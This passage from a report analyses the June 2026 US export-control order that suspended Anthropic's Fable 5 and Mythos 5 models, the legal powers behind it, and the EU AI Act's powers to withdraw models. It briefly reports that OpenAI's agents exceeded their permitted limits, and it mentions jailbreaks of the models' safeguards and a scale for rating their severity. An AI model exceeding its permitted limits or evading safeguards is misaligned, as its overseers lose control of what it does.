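On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that he confirmed this on X, and Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, dates Anthropic's announcement to the same day. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Press estimates of the interruption range from two to three weeks, but by Anthropic's dates it lasted a little over 18 days.

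Not every earlier partner regained access to Mythos 5 as soon as the controls ended. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the government to widen access to other domestic and international members of Glasswing. Any limit on access after that date was no longer based on the June order and would count at most as a requested restriction.

### What Anthropic agreed to

Lutnick's letter of 26 June did not explain what Anthropic's promise to cooperate on standards and releases involved. Four days later, the company published more specific commitments:

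- For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it will give government partners early access to both the model and its safeguards, so that they can test them before a broad release.
- It will investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, notify the government, and share its new safeguards for independent testing.
- It will set up teams for joint research and provide a significant amount of computing power for government testing.
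- It will work towards a shared, voluntary security standard for all frontier developers.

Anthropic describes these as partly a continuation of existing work and does not call them conditions for lifting the order. In his letter, however, Lutnick mentioned the company's promise just before he eased the controls, which suggests that the promise helped. The new classifier has a drawback for customers, because it flags more harmless requests during routine coding and sends them to Opus 4.8.

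Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. A jailbreak scores low on the first criterion if weaker models can already do the same thing, so Amazon's finding would have scored low on it if Anthropic's tests are right. Officials who worry about what other capabilities the safeguards might be blocking may not accept that measure.

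### How others reacted

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. Moussouris argued that defenders will fall behind attackers without models that can find flaws in this way. The order also cut off banks, government agencies and other organisations that were using Mythos-class models for defence, according to Miami Herald's *Amazon CEO just made things uncomfortable for Anthropic* (2026).

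Politicians abroad mostly took the shutdown as evidence that their countries depended on the United States. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, called it a "wake-up call" (Nolan, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026). The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5. The order was also at odds with the administration's own trade policy. Trump had created a programme in July 2025 to sell complete American AI systems to allies (Axios, *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026), and those allies had now seen the government cut off a leading American model in one evening.

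Other critics objected mainly to how the government had acted. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, said he couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic in particular or extreme hawkishness about national security. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned that it could make AI companies less open with the government about their models. According to S&P Global (2026), Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler later told a House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one.

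In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Transformer took much the same view, and called the order the worst version of a licensing regime because it was arbitrary and came after release. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the effect would be "a de-facto licensing regime", since companies would not want to cross the White House. An administration official largely confirmed this, saying that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the government first.

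### The order under the five conditions

Critics contest the order's ground more than any of the other four conditions. The authority, legal duty and target are beyond serious dispute, and the wider shutdown does not affect whether the order counts. Some critics suspected retaliation for the quarrel over the Pentagon's use of Claude, but Sacks denied any link. Only the stated ground matters for the test, and the risk of foreign military use that Reuters found in the letter is plainly a security ground. Trump's remark of 19 June does not change this, because officials can worry about a company's product even if the company itself is not a threat.

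The timing affects only which "first" the order can be called. Herrera and Nolan call it the first time the US government explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. Nolan makes a narrower claim, that it was the first use of export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use. The narrower claim is safer because it does not depend on whether withdrawing a model counts as limiting its release.

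The 90-minute demand earlier that Friday does not count separately under either reading, because it imposed no legal duty and Anthropic did not limit access in response. The South Korean case is less clear. A source close to Anthropic says the company received a government request to cut a telecommunications firm off from Mythos and quickly complied. That affected a single customer, but fewer people could use the model afterwards. If the White House's account of its threat is enough to confirm the request, the broad reading would count this as a US restriction on an Anthropic model some weeks before the order of 12 June.

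## Which powers does the US government have to stop a release?

No federal statute expressly lets an official approve or veto the release of an AI model. The Commerce Department relied on export control law for its June 2026 order. Three days after the order, Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the legal authority plausible and the facts murky. Lawyers have since learned which two provisions Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter cited, and the order stretches the meaning of both. Even on the broadest reading, export law doesn't cover a US company that offers its model only to US citizens in the United States, because the company isn't exporting anything.

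### How export controls work

The main statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under section 4812 (*Authority of the President*, U.S. Code), the President controls the export of items subject to US jurisdiction, their reexport between foreign countries, and their transfer between users within a foreign country. The President also controls some activities of US persons, such as work relating to missiles or to foreign military, security or intelligence services. BIS implements these powers through detailed rules called the Export Administration Regulations.

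An exporter has to work through the rules in order, starting with whether its product is "subject to" them. Nearly all goods, software and technology in the United States are. BIS stresses in its definition of the phrase that this gives it jurisdiction over a product but doesn't mean the product needs a licence. There is a major exception for published material. Under section 734.7 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), published technology and software generally fall outside the rules if they are unclassified, so BIS loses most of its authority over a model once its weights are free to download.

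The exporter then checks whether its plan counts as an export. Section 734.13 of the regulations, in BIS's *Export*, covers sending an item out of the country in any manner. It also covers deemed exports, in which a company gives "technology" or source code (the text that programmers write) to a foreign person inside the United States. The deemed-export rule leaves out object code, the version that a machine runs. A company in Boston can therefore let a French employee run a finished program, but it may need a licence before showing them the design documents. The regulations don't treat permanent residents (green-card holders) as foreign persons. Lutnick's letter used the term "foreign person", so on a strict reading it did not cover permanent residents, although Anthropic described the order as covering all foreign nationals.

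Whether an export needs a licence usually depends on the item, the destination and the buyer. BIS keeps a list of sensitive items, each with a classification number. Other rules require a licence even for unlisted items if the exporter knows that the type of buyer or use is forbidden.

With an is-informed letter, BIS makes that last judgement itself, and the company needs a licence regardless of what it knew before. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce has fairly regularly sent such letters to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China. They usually concern particular buyers and often come before a broader public rule. Nvidia received some in 2025, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Anthropic received the same kind of letter, but it covered every foreigner in the world.

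It cited section 4817(b)(1) of the Act, which covers emerging and foundational technologies, and section 744.22(b) of the regulations, which covers foreign military intelligence, according to Mayer Brown.

### Section 4817 and emerging technology

Congress wrote section 4817 for technologies that existing controls don't cover. The text on FindLaw requires Commerce to set controls on such technologies and allows interim ones, such as informing a person that an export needs a licence. The government's best argument from the text is that Lutnick gave exactly this kind of notice.

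But the power covers only technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". Subsection (a) requires a regular process in which several departments together identify technologies essential to national security. They must consider how far other countries have developed a technology and how controls would affect domestic research, and they must allow public comment. Kessler told Congress that the June order had not gone through an interagency review. Commerce could reply that identifying a technology is a separate step from writing a letter about it, and that BIS had already named AI as a candidate when it asked for comments on emerging technologies in November 2018. But that notice listed whole fields, such as neural networks and deep learning, and asking for comments on a field doesn't identify a technology within it. Calling the control "interim" doesn't avoid the requirement, because the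 phrase quoted above applies to interim controls too.

Section 4817 also requires Commerce to take into account the lists of restricted countries and the likely uses and users when it sets the level of control. The June order treated a Canadian programmer the same as a North Korean one, which is hard to reconcile with this duty, although a duty to take something into account is weak.

### Is a model "technology"?

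Section 4817 applies only to technology, which the Act defines more narrowly than everyday language does, as information necessary to develop, produce or use a product, software or another technology. A jet engine's blueprint qualifies because an engineer needs it to build the engine. Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick's letter did not say what anyone would need Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to develop, produce or use. The regulations' definition mentions "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996, long before anyone could have used it to mean a product like Claude.

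Commerce could argue that the model's answers contain the controlled technology. Mythos-class models can write working exploits, and the regulations already control some technology for hacking tools. A Harvard Law Review essay considers this theory and accepts that each answer reaches a user. But the letter required a licence for the two models by name, and did not mention answers or identify the controlled items they would help to make.

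Export control law fits the weights better, because they are a file that a company can send abroad. The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 put the weights of the most powerful closed models on the control list. It set the threshold at 10^26 training operations and exempted published weights. The rule could have stopped a developer from copying a frontier model to a data centre abroad, but Mayer Brown notes that it did not address whether a model is technology. Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. According to Holland & Knight, BIS then deleted the category for weights through the chip rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. A developer can now send weights abroad without a licence unless the user, the use, the destination or a letter from BIS requires one.

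If the law treats weights as software rather than technology, sending them abroad is still an export, but Section 4817 would not apply. It would also be harder to argue that sharing them with a foreign person in the US is a deemed export, since a file of numbers that only a machine can use looks more like object code than source code.

### Is API access an export?

When a customer uses a model through an API, the weights stay on the developer's servers. Under section 734.15 of the regulations (BIS, *Release*), a company releases technology or software when a foreign person inspects an item and this reveals technology or source code, or when people exchange technology or source code in speech or writing. Someone who chats with Fable 5 doesn't see its weights or code.

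For years Commerce had applied similar reasoning to cloud services. BIS (2009) told a company that renting out computing capacity is not subject to the regulations, because the provider sends the user no software or technology. It added that the provider need not ask about a customer's nationality. In a 2011 opinion quoted by Export Law Blog, the bureau said that a cloud provider makes no deemed export when its foreign network administrators monitor customers' data, because the provider is not the exporter of that data. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) extended the reasoning to finished programs, so letting a foreigner use software on a US server without downloading it does not count as exporting it.

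Companies had little other guidance. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) wrote that BIS was the only main US export agency to have issued formal guidance on cloud computing. Mayer Brown reports that industry has relied widely on the opinions and that they were still on the BIS website in June 2026.

AI models can be distinguished from these cases. The company that wrote to BIS in 2008 rented out machines on which customers ran their own programs, and it said it couldn't see what they ran. Anthropic provides the capability itself and screens the requests. The 2014 opinion also says there "may be export of technology" even when no software is transferred, which could describe a model that explains to a foreign user how to build a controlled item. The 2009 opinion warns that different facts may lead to different obligations.

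The order's treatment of employees has firmer support. The 2011 opinion covers staff who see customers' data, so it doesn't help a company whose foreign engineers work on its own source code. Showing them that code is a deemed export under the plain text of the rules, and a letter could require a licence for it if the risk is real. For ordinary customers, the better reading is that using the model was not an export under the rules as they stood in June. Mayer Brown finds further support for this reading in the Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress that would give BIS power over remote access, because the bill would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

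Commerce could have avoided the question by regulating the service instead of an export. Under the 2009 opinion, a cloud provider may need a licence if it knows that its service will directly help with missiles or with chemical or biological weapons, even though the service is outside the regulations. In December 2022 Congress widened the related power in section 4812 from foreign military intelligence services to foreign military, security or intelligence services. An order on this basis could forbid a US company from serving such users through an API. It would be much narrower than the June order, because most foreign customers have no connection to a military, security or intelligence service.

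### Can a rule about military intelligence cover every foreigner?

Section 744.22(b), as printed in BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, allows BIS to send letters about "specific exports" that carry an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence in certain countries. These are Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, plus a few embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea. Military-intelligence users include bodies such as Russia's GRU. Outside the listed countries, only organisations that the section names count as military-intelligence users.

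Under the section, a risk of diversion is enough for BIS to act, even if it can't show that a particular customer is a spy. BIS could therefore restrict sales to a harmless company that might pass the item on. This is the best argument for a worldwide order, because anyone can open an account from a third country, and a Chinese intelligence officer would be unlikely to disclose their job when registering. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* criticizes the order but acknowledges that providers know little about their users, because an account needs little more than an email address and a virtual private network can disguise the user's location.

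However, the same argument would justify cutting off Americans, since they too can pass on what a model writes. R Street notes that the order did not stop US citizens from forwarding the model's answers to foreigners. The order therefore failed to close one of the routes that a worldwide ban should have closed, yet it cut off the UK's AI Security Institute, which Stanciuc reports was testing the models at the time. It is also hard to see how every use of two products by every foreigner in the world counts as "specific exports". Mayer Brown accepts that public reports of the models' hacking skills gave BIS a factual basis for its concern, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

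After a letter arrives, BIS reviews licence applications under Section 744.22 with a presumption of denial, so Anthropic could not count on a licence even for a friendly customer. In practice, Anthropic got its first customers back when Lutnick narrowed the requirement.

A narrower letter would be much easier to defend. For example, BIS could forbid a developer to send weights to a named data centre or to serve a customer that BIS suspects of working for Chinese military intelligence. Mayer Brown suggests that once BIS knows which technical features concern it, it could also publish a control in a holding category for items not yet permanently classified. That would show every developer what is controlled, but companies would still need a licence only for exports.

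### The Legion lawsuit and judicial review

Legion LegalTech, which makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June (*Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, No. 1:26-cv-02225). Anthropic was not a party to the case. Legion is based in San Jose, but some of its developers work in Canada and lost access to Fable 5. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model. It argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Administrative Procedure Act. NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* reports that Legion wanted the court to set the order aside and planned to ask for a temporary block in the meantime.

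The case ended with these questions unanswered. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reports that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims by 7 July because the government had withdrawn the order a week earlier. Anthropic had the most direct grounds to sue, but it negotiated instead and had both models back within three weeks. HSF Kramer takes this as a sign that cooperating may be faster than suing. If other developers agree, courts may never rule on short orders.

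Legion would also have faced a serious obstacle in using the Administrative Procedure Act, the basis for most challenges to federal agencies. The Act requires public notice before many new rules and lets courts set aside arbitrary or unlawful decisions. Section 4821 of the U.S. Code (*Administrative procedure*) exempts functions under the export control statute from both the notice and court review provisions, with narrow exceptions. An earlier export statute had a similar exemption, and ACUS, a federal body that advises on administrative procedure, concluded that this exemption made licensing decisions "final and unreviewable".

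A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or that the agency acted entirely outside its powers. Courts rarely accept the second argument, which the Supreme Court compared to a Hail Mary pass in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025). An ordinary misreading of the statute isn't enough. The missing identification under section 4817 might be enough, because that section itself requires a comment period and the exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act doesn't remove that requirement. A developer could also ignore the order and dispute its legality when prosecuted, but few executives would try this because a wilful violation carries up to 20 years in prison.

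Constitutional claims have had some success in Anthropic's other dispute with the government, over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising its views on military AI (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). She found that officials had no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its own model. But in a separate case, a divided appeals court panel let the Pentagon exclude Claude from its supply chain. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company asked the court to reconsider. Neither case is about blocking a release, but Lin's ruling suggests that a developer with good evidence of retaliation could also challenge an export order, since the exemption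 in section 4821 does not override the First Amendment.

### Munitions rules, emergency powers and the Defense Production Act

The State Department controls weapons exports under a different statute, the Arms Export Control Act, and section 4817 leaves that power intact. If the department put a model with strong hacking skills on its munitions list, the developer would need permission to provide it to almost any foreigner, including allies. The weapons rules also cover helping foreigners use a listed item, so they would fit a hosted model better than the Commerce rules do. The government has listed software before, and kept strong encryption on the munitions list until 1996. But listing a general-purpose product would be drastic, and Americans at home would still have access to the model.

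Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the President can declare an emergency over a threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad, and then block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. An order under the Act could probably cover contracts with foreign API customers without having to classify them as exports. However, the Act protects the exchange of informational materials, such as publications and films. In 2020 two federal judges relied on such protections to block the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. A developer would argue that a model's answers are informational materials too. Section 4817 refers to the same protections, so a developer could also make this argument against the June order.

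The emergency act is more useful against foreign developers. It is the legal basis for Commerce rules on technology from foreign adversaries, which the department used in 2024 to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States. Commerce could try to use the same rules to keep a Chinese company's hosted model from American customers. They would not cover an American company whose model involved no foreign adversary.

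Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the President can allocate materials and services, make companies fill defence orders first, and demand information. A 2023 order by President Biden used the last of these powers to require reports on very large training runs, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The government could use the Act to get a model for itself, or perhaps to claim so much of a developer's computing capacity that a public launch had to wait. The Act is much less suited to banning a sale, because the President may control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that it is scarce and essential to national defence. A model that anyone can copy at almost no cost is not scarce in any normal sense, though the chips that run it may be.

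### A release to US citizens only

None of these powers clearly covers a US developer that checks passports and serves only US citizens inside the country. Americans lost access to Fable 5 under the June order because Anthropic couldn't sort its users by citizenship in time. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. If Anthropic builds a working citizenship check, a second order with the same wording could leave Americans with full access. The government would then have less power over the domestic market than it appeared to have in June.

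Export law still gives officials a lot of leverage. A developer may accept a domestic delay to avoid losing every foreign customer and foreign engineer, and with them much of its business. But the delay would be part of a bargain, since the developer would have no legal duty to withhold the model from Americans.

A direct domestic ban would also raise free-speech problems. Courts are very skeptical of prior restraint, an official order that forbids speech in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying such an order. The government can sometimes meet that burden on national security grounds. In 1979 a judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after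 others published similar material.

The encryption cases are closer to AI. In 1999 an appeals court panel held in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* that requiring a licence to publish encryption source code was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The full court later withdrew the decision to rehear the case, so it is not binding. In 2000 another appeals court agreed in *Junger v. Daley* that source code is protected speech, but it left room for regulation because code also makes computers do things.

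A developer that wants to publish weights can cite these cases, since it would be sharing a file with the public. Its argument is weaker than a programmer's, because people can learn how a program works by reading its source code but can't learn much by reading billions of weights. With a hosted model, the government would say it was regulating a commercial service, and the developer would answer that the service produces text that users have a right to receive. An order would have the best chance of surviving in court if it were short, based on specific evidence, and quickly reviewable by a judge. The June letter contained no evidence and set no end date.

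### What the states can do

States could in principle fill the gap in powers over domestic releases, because their laws can apply without a foreign customer. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the state attorney general could have asked a court for an order against violators.

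SB 53, which he signed a year later, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, release a report with each new frontier model and notify the state of serious incidents. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, but no state official reviews a model before launch or can block its release.

New York also weakened its bill. The legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 that would have banned the release of any frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that removed this ban and replaced most of the text with wording based on California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. A state could still use its general powers, such as consumer protection law, to ask a court to stop a dangerous product, but it could not rely on either state's AI act to prove its case.

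### Bills in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act would do the most to strengthen the legal basis of the June order. It would amend the Export Control Reform Act to let BIS regulate remote access to items subject to export regulations. The House passed it in January 2026, and it was still pending at the end of June. If it became law, Commerce would no longer have to argue that answering a prompt is an export. Commerce would still have to show that the model is a controlled item and that the risk justifies the breadth of the order. It would also gain no power over Americans in the United States.

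By August 2026 members of Congress had also introduced the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes both as early attempts to address some of the problems the June order exposed. The think tank argues that Congress may need to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model. Under its proposal, the government would have to disclose each restriction, developers could go to court, and Congress might be able to override the president. These safeguards would apply whichever law the president used and would also cover open models.

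Such a statute could cover a purely domestic release, which export law cannot. It would also make binding restrictions easier to count, because the government would have to announce them. A future administration might use a clear power more often than an uncertain one, but it would have to give reasons that a court could examine.

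## What can the European Union do to keep a model off its market?

Under the AI Act, a 2024 EU law, the European Commission (the EU's executive body) can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model, even if all of the model's users are EU citizens. The Commission has had this power since 2 August 2026, and the United States lacks it. The Commission can fine a developer that ignores a request, so whether a request would be a binding restriction depends on what "request" means.

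### Which models the Act covers

Only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 88 Enforcement of the Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. The Commission's AI Office handles daily enforcement.

Developers have the heaviest duties for models with "systemic risk", a term defined in SpringLex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*. The risk must be specific to highly capable general-purpose models and able to spread widely through the companies that build on them. It must also significantly affect the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Commission's examples, listed in Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), include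 biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control and cyber offence, a category that would easily cover the hacking skills that worried US officials in June.

The law presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computing power if it has equivalent capabilities or impact, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains.

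The systemic-risk duties still apply to developers who publish their model's weights, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Models already on the market when the duties began in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Act also excludes models that a company uses only for research or prototyping before launch, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes, so the Commission has little power over a model that stays inside a laboratory.

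### From an alert to an evaluation

A case can start with the scientific panel, 60 independent experts whom the Commission appointed on 1 June 2026. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The panel doesn't need proof, but the alert must set out facts and reasons, and a majority of the panel must support it. Under the panel's rules (EUR-Lex), the AI Office then has two weeks to process a complete alert. It can close the alert without acting. If it decides to act, it must first inform the AI Board, which represents the member states.

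The Commission can request the documents and other information it needs to check whether a developer is complying, without waiting for an alert. *Article 91* of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to state the legal basis, purpose, deadline and possible fines, and requires the developer to supply the information.

The AI Office must consult the Board before it evaluates a model, and may do so only if the information it has received is insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert. *Article 92* lets the European Commission request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, extends this access to the weights and to anything the developer's own employees can use. The Commission may also require the developer to switch off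 logging, so that the company can't see how officials are testing its model.

### Measures and commitments

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission make three kinds of request to a model's developer "where necessary and appropriate". The Commission may ask the developer to comply with certain duties under the Act. It may ask for measures to reduce a risk, but only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. It may also ask the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

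The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems. By analogy, withdrawing a model means no longer supplying it, and recalling it also means disabling it for customers who already have it. A recall would work for a hosted model but not for weights that people have downloaded.

Article 93 sets no separate threshold for withdrawal, the harshest measure. On a literal reading, the Commission could request a withdrawal without testing the model, although it must test the model before requesting a better filter. A developer would argue that EU law requires measures to be proportionate, so requesting a withdrawal can't require less evidence than requesting a filter. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) describes withdrawal as a step for "serious cases", which is a sensible expectation, but those words are not in Article 93.

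The AI Office may open a structured dialogue before it requests information, access or measures. If the developer of a systemic-risk model then offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action, ending the case. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle an investigation by promising to change their behaviour.

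If a developer commits to offering its model's hacking features only to vetted security firms and the Commission makes that commitment binding, the developer has a legal duty to keep other customers out. The decision can then count as a binding restriction, even though the company proposed the terms. If the developer quietly makes the same change during talks with the AI Office, it is only a requested restriction. A requested restriction is more likely. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes less formal "technical compliance dialogues" as the AI Office's first tool of choice.

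### Is a request binding?

One can argue from the text that a developer may refuse a request under Article 93. Under Articles 91 and 92, the developer "shall supply" what the Commission has requested. Article 93 has no such sentence, and it uses the word "binding" only for commitments.

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission may fine a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a measure requested under Article 93, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion. Article 101 sets the same maximum for every ground for a fine, although Christoph gives a ceiling of 1% for refusing information or access.

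A formal Article 93 request is better read as binding, so it meets the first two of the five conditions, on authority and duty. A fine for declining a request makes little sense unless the developer has a duty to comply. EU courts also judge an act by its legal effects rather than its name, so a developer could probably challenge the request itself before paying anything. The request can be binding even though a very rich company could keep its model online and pay, because the same is true of many legal duties, including some that Lutnick's letter imposed.

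A Commission measure that names a model meets the condition on the target. It must also reduce the number of users by restricting access, so a request for better filters would not count. The reason for the measure matters too. The Commission could also act against a developer that hides what data it trained on, but a withdrawal for that reason would be about transparency or copyright and would count only under the broad reading.

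The July regulation gives the Commission a more direct power. In urgent cases it may order interim measures "by decision", including one that prevents a model from reaching the market. To do so, the Commission must find a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers, and evidence that at first sight shows an infringement.

The Commission's power to issue interim orders under the regulation might not survive in court. The Commission based the regulation on two provisions that let it set out arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in fines. Neither provision mentions banning a model, so a developer could argue that the Commission used a procedural rule to give itself a new power. The Commission would presumably reply that Article 93 already lets it keep models off the market and that the regulation only speeds this up. Article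 101 doesn't list disobeying an interim order as a ground for a fine, so to punish a developer that ignored one, the Commission would probably have to prove the underlying infringement or add an Article 93 request.

### National authorities and banned practices

National regulators mostly supervise AI systems, such as a recruitment tool that a company has built on someone else's model. They can request documents, evaluate systems and impose fines, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). If they think the underlying model is the problem, they may ask the Commission to use its powers. When one company makes both the model and the system, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the AI Office supervises both, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

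The Act also bans some practices, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement*. Since 2 December 2026 the bans have covered systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. An order under these bans would normally target one use of AI and so fail the five-part test. An order that shut down the only app through which Europeans could reach a model would be harder to classify. Data protection authorities act under a separate law, as Italy's did in its privacy orders against chatbots.

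### What the Commission has done since August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, saw the process first-hand.

Some of the requests covered safety, security, outside testing and monitoring after launch. Mondaq reports that the Commission sent other requests to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal dialogues. Arab 48 instead links the safety requests to the 30 companies, and says some of them were Chinese. The Commission has not named the recipients.

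The documents were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a developer. According to Mondaq, a company may leave a simple request about an AI system unanswered. Article 91 has no such exception for models, and a developer that fails to comply can be fined.

On 11 September a journalist asked the Commission about incidents in which OpenAI's agents had exceeded their permitted limits. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Cornelißen considers it new for the Commission to raise a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission was also building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself.

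On 11 October Arab 48 reported that officials were still reviewing the companies' replies. Mätzler wrote on 2 December that the AI Office had also launched tools for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser. None of these steps removed anyone's access to a model, so none is a binding restriction under either reading. They make a later restriction easier, because the Commission can now check the companies' replies against its own tests.

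### How quickly could a model disappear?

Suppose a developer launches a hosted model in the EU, and the scientific panel learns that users can easily get it to plan attacks on power grids. The panel sends a complete alert. In the ordinary procedure, the AI Office requests information, tests the model and hears from the developer before the Commission requests that the developer withdraw the model. In the urgent procedure, the Commission skips those steps and issues an interim order after the alert.

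| Step | Time limit in the rules | Ordinary procedure (days) | Urgent procedure (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office assesses the alert and informs the Board | At most two weeks | 7 | 2 |
| Developer answers a request for information | The Commission decides | 7 | – |
| Office consults the Board and gets access to the model | The Commission decides | 7 | – |
| Office tests the model | None | 14 | – |
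| Developer comments on the planned measure | At least ten working days, unless urgent | 14 | – |
| Commission issues the measure | None | 3 | 3 |
| Developer cuts off EU users | The Commission decides | 2 | 1 |
| Total | | 54 | 6 |

The right to comment comes from Article 94, which applies a rule from EU product law. Most of the other durations are guesses about how quickly a determined Commission could act. They assume that the alert is convincing, that the Board raises no difficulties, and that the developer obeys and can identify users in the EU. The urgent procedure also requires early evidence of an infringement, such as evidence that the developer knew about the attacks and failed to report them.

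The shortest plausible time from alert to withdrawal is therefore about a week, and the process could be shorter without an alert. Either would still be slower than the June order, which Anthropic received about a day after Amazon's warning.

A case would probably take months. Christoph says the unit for systemic-risk models is small and the supply of qualified outside evaluators is even smaller. He also notes that the Commission opened several early cases against large platforms under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, but imposed no fines in the first year. If a developer refused to withdraw its model, the Commission would have to send preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply before it could impose a fine. Europeans could keep using the model in the meantime.

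### Models that arrive late without an order

So far, Europeans have missed out on models mainly because developers held them back. The GovAI study of such delays found that 11% of releases reached the EU late or never, and 7% reached the UK late or never. Together these make up almost exactly the study's 68 cases, so it seems to count a model twice if the developer held it back in both places.

Meta had the highest rates, about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK. Models that handle images, audio or live video seem to have faced greater barriers than text models. The researchers attribute nine cases mainly to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support.

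The delays rarely kept Europeans from the best model. The main exception was Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, whose web app reached the EU 71 days late. During that time, the model ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of overall ability, but European developers could use it through the API from the same day as Americans. Delays have generally become less common, and the study found none for publicly released models in the first five months of 2026.

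The researchers, whose study has not been formally peer reviewed, found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything. But their data end in May 2026, when the Act's duties for these models had applied for only ten months and the Commission could not yet enforce them. The data can't show whether the threat of a fine or a recall has since made developers more cautious.

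## Had other governments restricted AI systems before June 2026?

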